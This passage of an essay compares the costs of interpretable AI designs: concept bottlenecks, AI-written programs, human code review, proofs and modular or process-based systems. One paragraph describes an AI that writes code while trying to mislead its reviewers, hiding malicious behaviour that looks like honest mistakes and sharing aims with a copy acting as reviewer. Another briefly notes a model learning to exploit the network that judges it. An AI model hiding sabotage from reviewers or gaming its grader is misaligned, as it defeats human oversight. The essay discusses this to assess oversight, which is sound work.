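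Applying the formula to a large model would be risky. Children's stories use few words and simple plots, and a model of all human text needs far more features. The formula also has no lower limit, so it predicts that the loss will keep falling towards zero as the MLP widens, which can't be right for text that is partly unpredictable. At the widest and sparsest setting, 23% of the neurons were practically never active. Korznikov and colleagues offer the model mainly as a testbed for other interpretability methods, and its small size matters little for that purpose.

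### Steerling-8B and its named concepts

In all these models, training determines the features, and people find out later what they are. In a concept bottleneck, people (or another AI system) instead choose a list of concepts first, and the network has to estimate how strongly each one is present before it gives an answer. A lender's network might estimate "secure job" and "rising debt", then add up points for each.

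In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to Steerling-8B, a model from Guide Labs with eight billion weights. They needed a list of concepts that covers most written text, so they had a language model tag 44 million passages and condensed the tags into about 33,000 concepts. A second model then labelled the training text. In a small study, people rated how well concept names fitted groups of typical words. Machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

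The concept layer sits between the body of the network and the final step. It splits the numbers that the body produces into three parts: named concepts, unnamed concepts that training finds for itself, and a remainder. The score of a possible token *y* is then

*s*(*y*) = Σ_i k_i·(K_i·W_y) + Σ_j u_j·(U_j·W_y) + ε·W_y.

Here k_i and K_i are the strength and direction of named concept *i*, u_j and U_j are the strength and direction of unnamed concept *j*, ε is the remainder, and W_y holds the output weights for the token. The last step only multiplies and adds, so the contributions from the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the remainder add up exactly to the score. To see why the model wrote "verdict", someone can read off how many points "criminal law" contributed. This is an advance over most explanations made after training, which are approximations.

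### How much bypasses the named concepts

An exact split can still be uninformative if most of the score comes from unnamed parts. Madsen and colleagues report a "concept contribution" of 0.876 after the main stages of training. They add up the absolute values of three parts (named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder) and calculate the share that comes from the two kinds of concepts. If the named concepts contribute +3.0 points, the unnamed ones −1.5 and the remainder +0.5, the score is 2.0 and the concept contribution is 4.5/5.0, or 0.90, although the remainder accounts for a quarter of the score.

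A larger problem is that this measure counts named and unnamed concepts together, so a model could score 1.0 even if its named concepts contributed nothing. On average, at least 12.4% bypasses the named concepts, and the true share is higher by whatever the unnamed ones carry. They could carry a lot, because there are three times as many of them as named concepts, and up to 128 can take part in a prediction, compared with 32 named ones. Training also pushes the unnamed concepts to reproduce everything the named ones miss.

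The team tested a version without the remainder, in which every prediction had to go through the two kinds of concept. That model was so much less capable that they kept the remainder. The company's own experiments are therefore evidence that making a model interpretable reduces its capability, though this evidence applies to the stricter design and not to the one they chose.

The names may also be incomplete. In the paper's example, a "sports" concept also carries hidden information about gender. The points for "sports" would still add up correctly, but the label would mislead the reader. To check the names, the team had a language model rate how well the words that each concept makes more likely match its label, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. They also tried to steer the model by adding a concept's direction while it wrote. On a score that combines the concept's presence with the text's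 quality, the model steered this way after further training got 1.15 out of 2, about the same as the 1.16 that an earlier version got when the concept was described in the prompt.

Everything below the concept layer is as opaque as in other language models. The layer contains about 4% of the model's weights. The rest are in the body, where training determined how the model gets from a paragraph about a trial to the concept "criminal law". The paper acknowledges this and doesn't claim that people can understand the entire model.

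### The claim of a fixed cost

Madsen and colleagues tested whether the concept layer worsens performance more as models grow by training models over a thousandfold range of compute. Half of the models predicted text from left to right, and half were diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens in any order within a block, as Steerling-8B does. The team trained both kinds with and without the layer and fitted the best loss at each compute budget to a power of compute. The exponent was −0.060 without the layer and −0.070 with it for left-to-right models, and −0.053 without it and −0.072 with it for diffusion models. They conclude that interpretability adds a "small, fixed" offset for each kind of model rather than a penalty that grows with scale.

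The team attributes these exponents to the size of the concept layer in small models, not to a faster rate of improvement that would eventually let models with the layer overtake the others. Every model had the same list of concepts, so the layer accounted for about 89% of the weights in the smallest models. This raised their losses and made the later improvement look steeper than it was.

The sweeps therefore show that the tax did not visibly grow over this range. They don't show how large it is, because a change in exponents doesn't correspond to any single multiple of compute. The team also used the small models to predict a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, but the actual loss was 2.72, about 4% higher. With an exponent of −0.072, training a model with little more than half the compute would raise its loss by that much, so a forecast of this accuracy could easily miss a twofold tax.

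The comparison with other companies' models is harder to interpret. Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven standard tests. Six open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much training compute, range from 48.2% to 67.3% and average 57.8%. The company describes this gap as within about 10%. The gap is wider after the models are trained to follow instructions. Steerling-8B then averages 33.6% on six tests, about a quarter below the 45.4% average of five rival models.

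Some of that gap surely comes from the smaller training budget, and some from mistakes. The team hid too many tokens late in training, which lowered the model's scores on general knowledge, and used too little mathematics and code. They later repaired part of the damage. The first comparison may favor Steerling-8B, because the two models it beats, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek 7B, date from around 2023, and training data has improved since then. The clean test would be to train the same eight-billion-weight model on the same text without the concept layer.

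Guide Labs has a commercial interest in the conclusion that interpretable models are competitive, and its staff designed both the model and the measures of its interpretability. Outside replication would therefore be useful, particularly of the fixed offset. The paper does report several unfavorable results, including how much worse the model performs without the remainder and the failures in training.

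### How the price depends on what people can read

| Design | Largest scale | What people can read | What stays opaque | Cost against a dense model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse weights (Gao and colleagues) | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Single connections and a few whole circuits | Most other behaviour | 100–1,000 times, for training and running |
| ParityTransformer (Mack and colleagues) | 1.3 billion weights | Features that enter each MLP | Attention and the weights inside MLPs | 8–14 times for training |
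| Sparse Transformer (Korznikov and colleagues) | Five layers, children's stories | The active neurons in each MLP | Attention | Roughly 3–6 times per layer |
| Steerling-8B (Madsen and colleagues) | 8 billion weights | Points that named concepts add to the output | The whole body, unnamed concepts and the remainder | "Small, fixed" offset, by the company's account |

Among the designs trained on ordinary text or code, training takes more compute the deeper into the network people can read. Steerling-8B makes the final step readable and appears to need little extra compute. The ParityTransformer shows what goes into the MLP in every layer and takes around ten times the usual compute. Gao and colleagues can trace single connections from input to output, but their models take a hundred times the usual compute or more. Superposition would explain this pattern, since making more of the network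 readable rules out more of the packing that makes dense networks efficient. The teams used different data, model sizes and ways of estimating compute, so the figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

None of these models is fully legible. People constrained the form of each model's content and then studied the result, but gradient training found the content itself, including how Steerling-8B recognises its named concepts. The multiples therefore measure the extra training needed for partial legibility. Nobody has measured how much a completely understood language model would need, because nobody has built one. Better methods could lower the known multiples. The ParityTransformer, which appeared eight months after the sparse-weight models, has a far lower one. Part of that reduction came from clever engineering, and part from settling for less legibility. The ParityTransformer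 leaves attention uninterpreted, and its features scored worse on description than those an autoencoder finds in a dense model.

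## The labour of understanding, and programs written by AI

The cost estimates for sparse and filtered networks cover computing but not the time people then spend working out what the readable parts mean, which may cost more. Rohin Shah and Daniel Filan argued about this in 2020, in the same online discussion where Shah criticised Rudin's work. Filan, then a doctoral student working on ways to make neural networks more modular, wanted developers to understand a trained network's mechanisms well enough to tell, before releasing it, whether it was dangerous. Shah supported the research but thought that goal far too expensive.

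Shah starts with the best case, a network that divides cleanly into modules. Doubling the size of the network then doubles the number of modules to study and the labour required, so the cost of understanding the network may remain a fixed multiple of the cost of building it. If people must also check how the modules affect one another, the labour grows faster than the network, because 100 modules form 4,950 pairs and 200 form 19,900. Understanding then takes a growing share of the budget, and eventually most of it.

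Shah roughly estimated that understanding an image classifier cost 50,000 times as much as training one. Training cost about $50 at the time, and he guessed that Chris Olah's team at OpenAI had put about ten person-years into understanding a single classifier, which comes to $2.5 million at $250,000 per person-year. Even a ratio of 100 seemed prohibitive to him, and Filan agreed that 100 was probably somewhat too high.

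Filan replied that Olah's team had spent much of its time learning what to look for, so later projects should be cheaper, and that a better theory of how capable systems work inside would save more. He also pointed out that training costs rise faster than model size, because a larger network needs more computing per step and probably more steps. From early scaling studies he estimated that the cost of training grows as the number of weights *N* to the power 1.6. If the labour of understanding grows as *N*^*k*, the ratio between them changes in proportion to

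*N*^(*k* − 1.6).

For a model 1,000 times larger, Shah's ratio would fall from 50,000 to about 790 if labour grows in proportion to size (*k* = 1), but rise to about 790,000 if labour grows with the square of size (*k* = 2). Shah found the exponent of 1.6 reasonable but doubted that labour would grow slowly enough for the ratio to fall.

The total cost can also be impossibly high even when the ratio falls. The classifier that Olah's team studied has roughly seven million weights. At the same rate of work, a model with a trillion weights would take about 1.4 million person-years to understand, at a cost of some $360 billion. Shah also expected the work to get harder, because people already have the concepts they need to describe pictures but may lack the ones that a superhuman system uses.

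### One module at a time

Much depends on when people study a system. Filan thought laptops were transparent enough for his purposes because their makers can explain each subsystem and how the subsystems combine. Another participant added that engineers had built up this understanding over many years. Developers of neural networks could do the same by training a few small modules, understanding them, building larger modules from them, and so on.

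Shah accepted that this would produce an understood system, but thought it would be much less competitive. When developers train a whole network at once, every weight adjusts to reduce the final error. Modules finished one at a time can't adapt to what later modules turn out to need, and work on each has to wait until somebody understands the one before. Nobody in the discussion estimated how large this loss would be. Speech recognition suggests the loss can matter, since many developers there eventually replaced separately designed stages with a single network.

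Shah mainly criticised Filan's own plan, in which developers train the whole network at once, with a penalty that encourages modularity, and study it afterwards. He compared this to studying a laptop that fell from the sky when nobody had yet built one. As a compromise, he suggested training a moderately capable network all at once, finding out what its modules do, and reusing them in a more capable one.

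Filan hoped that once people had a description of a module, they could retrain the module to match it more closely. Shah answered that if the description ran fast enough, they could also use it in place of the module. He guessed that this would not work very well, because he doubted that most modules have a clean description.

### Constructability

Both of them assumed that people would do most of the work. The strongest recent reply to Shah is that AI systems can supply the labour. In 2024 two researchers at the French safety centre CeSIA proposed using it to avoid large trained networks altogether. Under their plan, which they call constructability, language models write ordinary programs to do the jobs that neural networks do now:

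1. Developers start with a simple program for one narrow job, such as loading a dishwasher. Where plain code isn't good enough yet, the program may call very small neural networks, each with a single task.
2. They run the program, in a simulation if mistakes would be costly, and collect its failures.
3. A language model works out what caused a failure and writes a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code that others can examine before it takes effect.
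4. Other models and people review the change, and automated tests check that whatever worked before still works.
5. If the change is clear and passes the tests, the developers add it to the program.
6. They release only the audited program. The language model that wrote it stays confined to the laboratory.

A person can read each change, unlike a step of gradient training. For a program that plays Go, an existing engine would pick out the losing move, a language model would explain the better move, and another would turn the explanation into code.

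The proposers quote a forecast that the developer of a leading model in 2030 could run enough copies to do 1.8 million years of human work. That would cover even the 1.4 million person-years for a trillion weights. They also estimate that a broadly knowledgeable program would have 100 million lines, which they say is the length of Apple's macOS. This assumes ten lines of code for each of the roughly ten million concepts a person would know after learning one a minute for twenty years. Ten million is a high estimate, because it allows no time for sleep. The weakest assumption is ten lines per concept, which is plenty for a rule about late payments, but nobody knows how many lines it takes to recognise a dog.

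The proposers also point to Stockfish, which gained nearly 800 Elo points between its first and tenth versions while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. So a program can improve a lot without becoming too long to read. But a small neural network then beat Stockfish's hand-written evaluation by about 90 Elo points.

Their own experiment was less encouraging. A language model listed the parts of a flower and how they fit together, for example that petals around a central disk make a flower head. The researchers cut photographs into segments, trained one tiny network to recognise petals and another to recognise disks, and combined them into a flower-head detector that was right about 85% of the time. The complete program told pictures of one type of flower, mostly daisies, from other pictures with 76% accuracy. An ordinary small network reached 92%, making a third as many errors. The researchers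 also had to sort the segments by hand, because the AI models they tried were too unreliable.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

AI-written programs do much better when a computer can score each attempt. FunSearch, which DeepMind presented in 2023, combines a language model with automatic scoring. One of its problems was to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions in each dimension, without any three of them lying on a line. People wrote a short program that adds points in order of priority, and the language model wrote only the function that sets the priorities. The computer ran each version, kept those that produced the largest sets, and gave some of the best to the model as a starting point for the next attempt. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, while the previous record was 496. The researchers could also read the programs, and in a related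 problem they noticed a symmetry in the code and used it to find better solutions.

AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's 2025 successor to FunSearch, can change whole programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method known since 1969. It also wrote a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which DeepMind says recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. DeepMind chose this rule over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning because the rule performed better and was easier to interpret, debug and predict.

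*Code Evolution for Control* (2026) applied FunSearch and two similar methods to LunarLander, a standard exercise in landing a simulated spacecraft. The resulting programs were competitive with trained networks and much easier to interpret. All these problems are narrow, though, and each has a score that a computer can calculate thousands of times, while no such score exists for common sense.

### World models written as code

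A general agent also needs a world model, which predicts what will happen after each possible action. Most of the recent ones are neural networks. *ProDVI* (2026) describes two methods from 2024, Code World Models and WorldCoder, in which a language model writes the world model as a Python program and repairs the program when its predictions fail.

Suppose an agent is exploring a simple game, and its program contains the rule that pushing a door opens it. The agent pushes a locked door and nothing happens. The language model receives the failed prediction and adds a condition that the agent must be holding a key. The language model keeps revising the program until it reproduces every step the agent has recorded. A search procedure can then plan with the program, much as a chess engine plans with the rules of chess. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that WorldCoder takes little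 compute to run, because it doesn't call the language model while it acts. *Schema* (2026) describes a more recent agent that works similarly and lets people inspect and replay every revision.

An agent of this kind comes close to a legible design that learns its own content, which neither Soar nor Cyc managed on a large scale. But a program that matches every recorded step can still be wrong about the next one, for instance if some doors need a different key. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) adds that programs are easy to verify but each environment needs a new one, while learned models represent their environments more faithfully. Code also suits some kinds of change better than others. *CASSANDRA* (2026) uses it only for the predictable part of a simulation, such as paying fixed salaries. *ProDVI* uses AI-written programs only to give a neural network a head start in training,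 then stops using them.

### Programs against trained networks

Several projects in 2026 compared AI-written programs with trained networks on the same tasks. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to play computer games without training any network. One game was Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. An early version of Codex's program scored 387. It returned every ball, but the ball had settled into a loop and no longer hit any bricks. Codex examined a recording and added a rule to aim slightly off target whenever the score had not risen for a while, which raised the score to 507. A correction for fast, low balls raised it to 839, and further adjustments raised it to 864, the maximum. People can state the reason for each change.

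Codex also wrote a controller for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The controller combines a rhythmic gait with short-range planning in a physics simulator. It scored over 6,000, which is in the range that trained networks commonly reach. Results on a set of 57 Atari games were uneven. In Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long exploration, one run scored 400 points by replaying a fixed series of 86 moves.

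*Code to Control* (2026) compared AI-written programs with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, on six Atari games. The programs scored higher on all six when PPO had trained for 100,000 steps. When PPO had trained for 20 million steps, the programs still scored higher on three. Trained networks thus seem to need far more experience, but they often catch up once they have it. Developers can usually run a game for as many steps as they like.

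The newest comparison, *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), gives the coding agent an extra advantage. Codex, running on the GPT-6 Astra model, could read each environment's source code before writing a program to act there. The tasks included StarCraft battles, simulated control problems and following written instructions in a small grid world. The finished programs ran without a language model, on test situations whose results Codex never saw. Zhang and colleagues report that the programs matched or beat conventional reinforcement learning with much less experience.

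Access to the source code made a difference, according to their comparison with programs that Codex wrote without it. The result is therefore weaker evidence about the physical world, which has no source code. Counting steps in the game also makes the programs in all these studies look better than they are, because the language models had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, very likely including advice on how to play Breakout.

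Finished programs are also very cheap to run. *AutoHarness* (2026) had a language model write programs for 16 one-player text games. Running them cost almost nothing, while testing two versions of GPT-5.2 on the same games cost about $640. The approach is much harder to use for two-player games, where a program usually has to search an opponent's possible replies.

### Whether code can see or use language

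A printout of a network's weights is technically code, so the question is whether a program with parts that people can name could do the same job. For perception, the evidence that it could is weak. Weng's Breakout program can work from the screen image alone, but it finds the ball, paddle and bricks by their colours. The flower program needed small neural networks and still fell well short. Weng is enthusiastic about AI-written rules but cannot imagine an agent solving ImageNet in pure Python without a network.

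*Code World Model* (2026) suggests which tasks can be written as code and which still need a trained network. In its system, a coding agent writes the program that keeps track of a visual world, and a learned video model draws it. Code can easily record that a cup has fallen off a table, but nobody has written a plain program that turns this fact into a convincing picture or recovers it from an arbitrary photograph.

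None of these projects tried to replace a language model. One reader of the constructability proposal suggested a small test, which was to take a network that produces simple children's stories and rewrite it as readable code. AI would ease the shortage of labour that held back hand-written rules, but writing rules faster won't help if much of the knowledge can't be stated briefly in words or symbols.

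### A million lines in eleven days

Where plain code can do the job, AI systems now write it extremely fast. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and recurring memory errors made it crash or leak memory. Sumner chose Rust because it rules out many such errors.

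Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another made the corrections. The first complete draft had about 16,000 errors that prevented it from running, so Sumner set the copies to work on those, and then on every failing test. The whole translation took 11 days, added just over a million lines and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed a year.

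Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a version of Claude that the company had not yet released, so he had reasons to present the project favourably. Willison (2026) looked inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found the number of a Bun version that had not yet been publicly released, which is some outside evidence for Sumner's statement that the tool already uses the translation.

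At ten seconds a line, one person would need about a year and a half of full-time work to read a million lines. Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute at its peak, so it would have taken more than 200 people reading at that speed to keep up. Sumner read a lot of the code next to the original, checked that the AI reviewers were catching real differences, and relied on a test suite that makes over a million separate checks.

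Despite all this, 19 known errors got through, which the team later fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line both performed an action and checked its result. Someone could have read every word of that line without realising that Rust removes this kind of check, along with the action inside it, from the version that users receive. The missing action stopped a feature that updates web pages during development from working in some cases.

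The translation was also unusually easy to make legible, because people had written and understood the original and Sumner told Claude to keep its structure. People have no such original to help them understand a program that an AI system writes from scratch.

### The limit on human review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief asked in June 2025 for twice as many completed pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

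| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing them (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that the number of pull requests without any human review rose roughly ninefold, from 11 out of 100 at the start to about 99 out of 310. The number that received a written comment rose by about two thirds, so people were still reviewing but could not keep up. Throughout, about half of all pull requests got a human approval without comment, and the records don't show how carefully those reviewers had read the code.

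Quality did not obviously drop at the company. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and bug fixes did not noticeably follow AI-written changes more often than new features did. But He and colleagues warn that these measures can miss defects and code that is hard to maintain. The company is also only one case, and it had unlimited budgets for AI tools. Still, it had good reason to catch faults in its own products, and it handled the shortage of reviewers mainly by having machines do the reviews. A developer growing an AI system by constructability's method would face the same shortage and need people to understand the changes as well as approve them.

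### Code that nobody has read

A million lines of code that no person has read are easier to make legible than a million weights, though they are not yet a legible design. A program has named parts with limited connections, so an engineer can open the one that failed and study it without the rest. Understanding well-organised code that nobody has read would still take labour, but probably much less than the labour Shah describes.

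Badly organised code takes more work to understand. Weng warns that if nobody simplifies a program as it gains new rules, it will become too tangled for even a coding agent to maintain. XCON's maintainers had this trouble with about 6,200 rules, and AI could write that many in minutes.

AI systems could also do the reading and report to people. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), language models write game strategies as code and can be asked to add comments explaining the strategy. But those comments may describe the code incorrectly. If the explanation comes from an opaque network and people have no way to check it, they are trusting that network again.

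The danger is greatest if the AI that writes the code is trying to mislead its reviewers. A commenter on the constructability proposal brought up the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in code that looks innocent. The hidden behaviour can pass for an honest mistake, so reviewers would have to rule out every bug to exclude it. A second AI reviewer helps less if it is a copy of the model that wrote the code, as it was for Bun, because the two may share blind spots or, in the worst case, aims. The commenter suggested strict coding rules like those used at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. One of those rules requires nearly every loop to have a fixed limit on its repetitions, which an automatic tool can verify.

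### What machine-checked proofs add

A proof lets people rely on a property of code without reading the code. Rust's compiler, which turns the code into a runnable program, does this on a small scale. It rejects ordinary Rust code that could use a piece of memory after the program has released it. This guarantee covers every possible run, while a test covers only the runs someone tried. But about 4% of Bun's Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't give the full guarantee, and all 19 known errors passed its checks.

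Full proofs go further. In 2009 a team in Australia finished a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took around 20 person-years. At that rate, Bun's 780,000 lines would take about 1,800 person-years. AI could do this work too, and people would not have to trust its proofs, because a short program that they understand can check every step, whoever wrote it.

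People still have to read the specification and decide whether it describes what they want. The specification for a sorting program takes one sentence: the output contains the same numbers as the input, in ascending order. Nobody knows how to write a specification for a program that recognises daisies, because the only definition of success is a large set of labelled pictures. The people who proposed constructability doubt formal proofs for a related reason. A proof about a robot in a kitchen holds only if its mathematical description of the kitchen is accurate, and that description would have to be extremely detailed. A proof also doesn't explain how a program works, so people could have good reason to trust a program that none of them understands.

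## Legible structures built around learned parts

A proof checker lets people rely on an answer without knowing how it was found. Some designers apply the same idea to whole AI systems, accepting that the learned parts will stay opaque and trying to make the structure around them understandable. The lender, for example, could use one network to read payslips and write down the applicant's income, a second to read bank statements and write down her debt repayments, and the original three-line program to decide. A loan officer could compare the stated income with the payslip, correct it, and see which line led to a refusal. The officer still couldn't tell how the first network got from a photograph of a payslip to the number 3,000, or which unusual payslips it would misread.

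A mixed design of this kind can let people inspect the messages between the parts, the plan they follow, the division of tasks and, in some fields, a proof that the result is correct. It doesn't explain how each part produces its output, so people learn less from the design when more of the difficult work happens inside the parts.

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit rules or logic. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) describes a system by Jiayuan Mao in which a network recognises objects in a scene and a symbolic program answers questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. Mao says a pure neural network needs 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy on this task, while her system matches that with a tenth as many and reaches 92% with a hundredth. The legible structure reduced the training data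 needed, though the task was set in a very simple world of balls and cubes.

Hybrid systems are often weakest where one kind of system passes its output to the other. When Lenat and Marcus had GPT-3 translate an English question into Cyc's logical language, the result looked right at first, but it represented the thing touching a blue object as a date. Sutton told *Nature* that adding a hand-made symbolic element is "probably a mistake", but most members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed in 2025 thought that neural networks alone would not reach human-level intelligence.

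### Comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler makes the broadest proposal for a mixed design. He argues that general AI could consist of many specialised services, such as translation, engineering design and theorem proving, plus services that develop new ones. He calls this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. Together, the services could do any task, but no single agent would need all the abilities.

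Drexler thought it unwise to rely on networks being transparent, so he looked for ways to control systems at the boundaries between services. A component can't use information it has never received, in training or afterwards. People can also monitor which services a component calls. A system that organises food production would normally call services for preparing and delivering food. A call to a service for making neurotoxins could trigger a warning, even if nobody could interpret the system's internal numbers.

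He expected developers to lose little by using this structure. Customers want particular services, and no service needs every ability, so pressure to cut costs should lead developers to remove whatever a service doesn't use. Engineers already prefer components that they can test separately and reuse. He argues that human oversight need not slow basic AI research, because the results of that research don't act on the world directly, and that developing applications already involves finding out what people want.

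Drexler's prediction that abilities far from a system's task would be "reliably absent", such as theorem proving in a vision system, has held up poorly. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post written more than four years later, objects that he neglected foundation models, which are large networks that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many jobs. Drexler's report had left the post's writer with the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. Instead, the language model that sorts a company's email today can usually also write code and prove theorems. Restricting the service to email limits what people ask of the model but doesn't remove its other abilities.

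Foundation models also weaken the checks that Drexler wanted between services. He relied on independent systems to compete with and criticise one another, but services that run on copies of the same model are not independent.

Drexler's picture of how people would use AI has held up better. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, credits him in the newsletter *Import AI 441* with foreseeing that the first truly powerful AI would arrive as many interacting services. In his retrospective *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler points to the spread of systems that combine several models and tools. He now recommends organising powerful AI like a human institution. Competing models would draft plans, people would choose among the plans with AI advice, specialised systems would carry out tasks within fixed budgets, and other systems would monitor the results. People could read the plans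 and budgets, but each model would be as opaque as before.

### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture, a London company founded in 2022, wanted to restrict the parts as well as the arrangement. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposes systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". It uses "Magic" to mean any computation that works without anyone knowing why. Developers would use as little Magic as possible and record where it is, much as Rust programmers mark the code that the compiler can't fully check. Each system would also stay within roughly human abilities, so that people could predict its limits. One test is whether a company could replace its human workers with these systems without much change in how the work gets done.

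Conjecture did not try to match the most capable models. It admitted that its path was slower, and noted that AlphaZero was both stronger than Deep Blue and in some sense simpler. *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) concedes that the company's systems will be less powerful than superintelligence, and says that this is the point. Conjecture instead offered customers reliability, through workflows they could read, edit and correct. This could suit a firm that needs dependable paperwork, but it becomes less attractive as general models become more reliable.

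Readers of the first proposal asked which earlier work had shown that anyone could build powerful systems from understandable parts. Conjecture withheld most technical details for fear of helping developers who were racing towards more powerful AI, and neither of these two documents contains test results. One reader also doubted that human-like systems would be safe, since people often fail to stop their own companies from behaving dangerously.

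By December 2024 the company was calling its approach "cognitive software". In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) want developers to use AI to run the kind of instructions a manager might write for an intern, and to build and test those instructions like other software. They tell a story about Oracle's database, whose code is so tangled that programmers run millions of tests after changing a single line. AI developers are worse off, in their view, because they can't even test one part of a network in isolation. They also observe that engineers in most fields can't get much further than their understanding allows, whereas AI developers can gain capability just by adding data and computing power. Rivals could therefore improve without the work of understanding, which is probably the main reason the company's approach had trouble competing.

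Conjecture looked for partners for *Tactics*, a programming product it described as the foundation of cognitive emulation. According to Wikipedia's article on Connor Leahy, he ran the company until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI. Without public results, nobody outside the company can tell how capable a cognitive emulation would be.

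### Judging the steps instead of the result

*The spectrum* (2022), from Ought, a research group that built an AI assistant for reading scientific literature, distinguishes two ways to train a system. In outcome-based supervision, developers adjust the whole system according to its final results. In process-based supervision, they judge whether each step is sensible. Similarly, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for unfolding them, although nobody had watched a similar telescope unfold in space.

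Suppose someone wants to know whether iron supplements would help her. A process-based assistant would clarify the question, then search for studies, check each one for relevance, method and bias, discard the weak ones and summarise the rest. If nothing remained, it would broaden the question and search again. Developers could train a separate network for each step on human examples, and a user could inspect the list of rejected studies.

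Ought's argument that its approach can be competitive concerns tasks whose results come too late or never, such as choosing a policy for its effects in thirty years. These tasks provide no outcomes to train on, but people can still judge whether an argument is sound. The group was less confident about tasks with quick feedback. Its co-founder Stuhlmueller wrote in *My notes for managees at Ought* that splitting tasks up may be safer "if it can scale as well as end-to-end training". End-to-end training means training all the parts together on the final result.

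If a task is split into six steps that each succeed 95% of the time, and any failure makes the answer wrong, the whole process succeeds only 74% of the time. Steps trained separately also can't adapt to one another, which was Shah's objection to building networks one module at a time.

Early results were nevertheless good. In 2023 OpenAI trained one network to grade each step of a mathematical solution and another to grade whole solutions by their final answers. Each network then picked the attempt it graded highest from up to 1,860 attempts at each problem. The network that graded steps picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems, and the other for 72%. But the first network had learned from about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps.

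Developers of later reasoning models mostly rewarded outcomes. When the Chinese company DeepSeek presented its model R1 in January 2025, it listed step-by-step rewards among its unsuccessful attempts. Its researchers found steps hard to define and hard to judge automatically, and the model could learn to exploit the network that judged it. They instead rewarded correct final answers, which a computer can easily check in mathematics and programming. Ought's assistant, Elicit, became a separate company in 2023. The question remains open for tasks without timely outcomes, where Ought's case was strongest, because outcome-based training has done better only on tasks whose answers could be checked quickly.

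### A proposer and a checker in mathematics

Mathematics suits mixed designs unusually well, because a computer can check a proof exactly. In January 2024 Google DeepMind presented AlphaGeometry, which pairs a language model with a program that derives facts by fixed geometrical rules. Suppose a triangle has two equal sides, AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The rule program finds no proof on its own, so the language model suggests a new point D, halfway between B and C. The triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, so the rule program derives that they have the same shape and that the two angles are equal. Readers can follow each step of this proof, although nobody can trace in the network's weights why it suggested D.

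AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, the leading contest for school students. Its rule program alone solved 14, or 18 with hand-written advice on which points to add. Other researchers later combined simple deduction rules with an algebraic method from the 1970s and solved 21 of the 30 on an ordinary laptop, in at most five minutes each. In this narrow field, a program made entirely of understood parts came close to matching AlphaGeometry's mix of rules and learned parts.

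AlphaProof extended the idea to other kinds of mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. AlphaProof proposes a step, and Lean either rejects it or displays what remains to be proved. This meant DeepMind could treat proving as a game like chess, with what remains to be proved as the position, proof steps as moves and nothing left to prove as a win. DeepMind used AlphaZero's training method to train AlphaProof on about a million problems that a language model had translated into Lean.

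At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems. They scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. People first translated the problems into formal language by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. This was still a strong result for mixed designs. The checker made the answers trustworthy and gave AlphaProof a reliable signal to learn from.

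A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini solved five of the six new problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental general model, whose proofs former medallists graded. Neither model used a formal checker on its proofs, so finding proofs at this level evidently doesn't require one. But people had to read the proofs to check whether they were correct.

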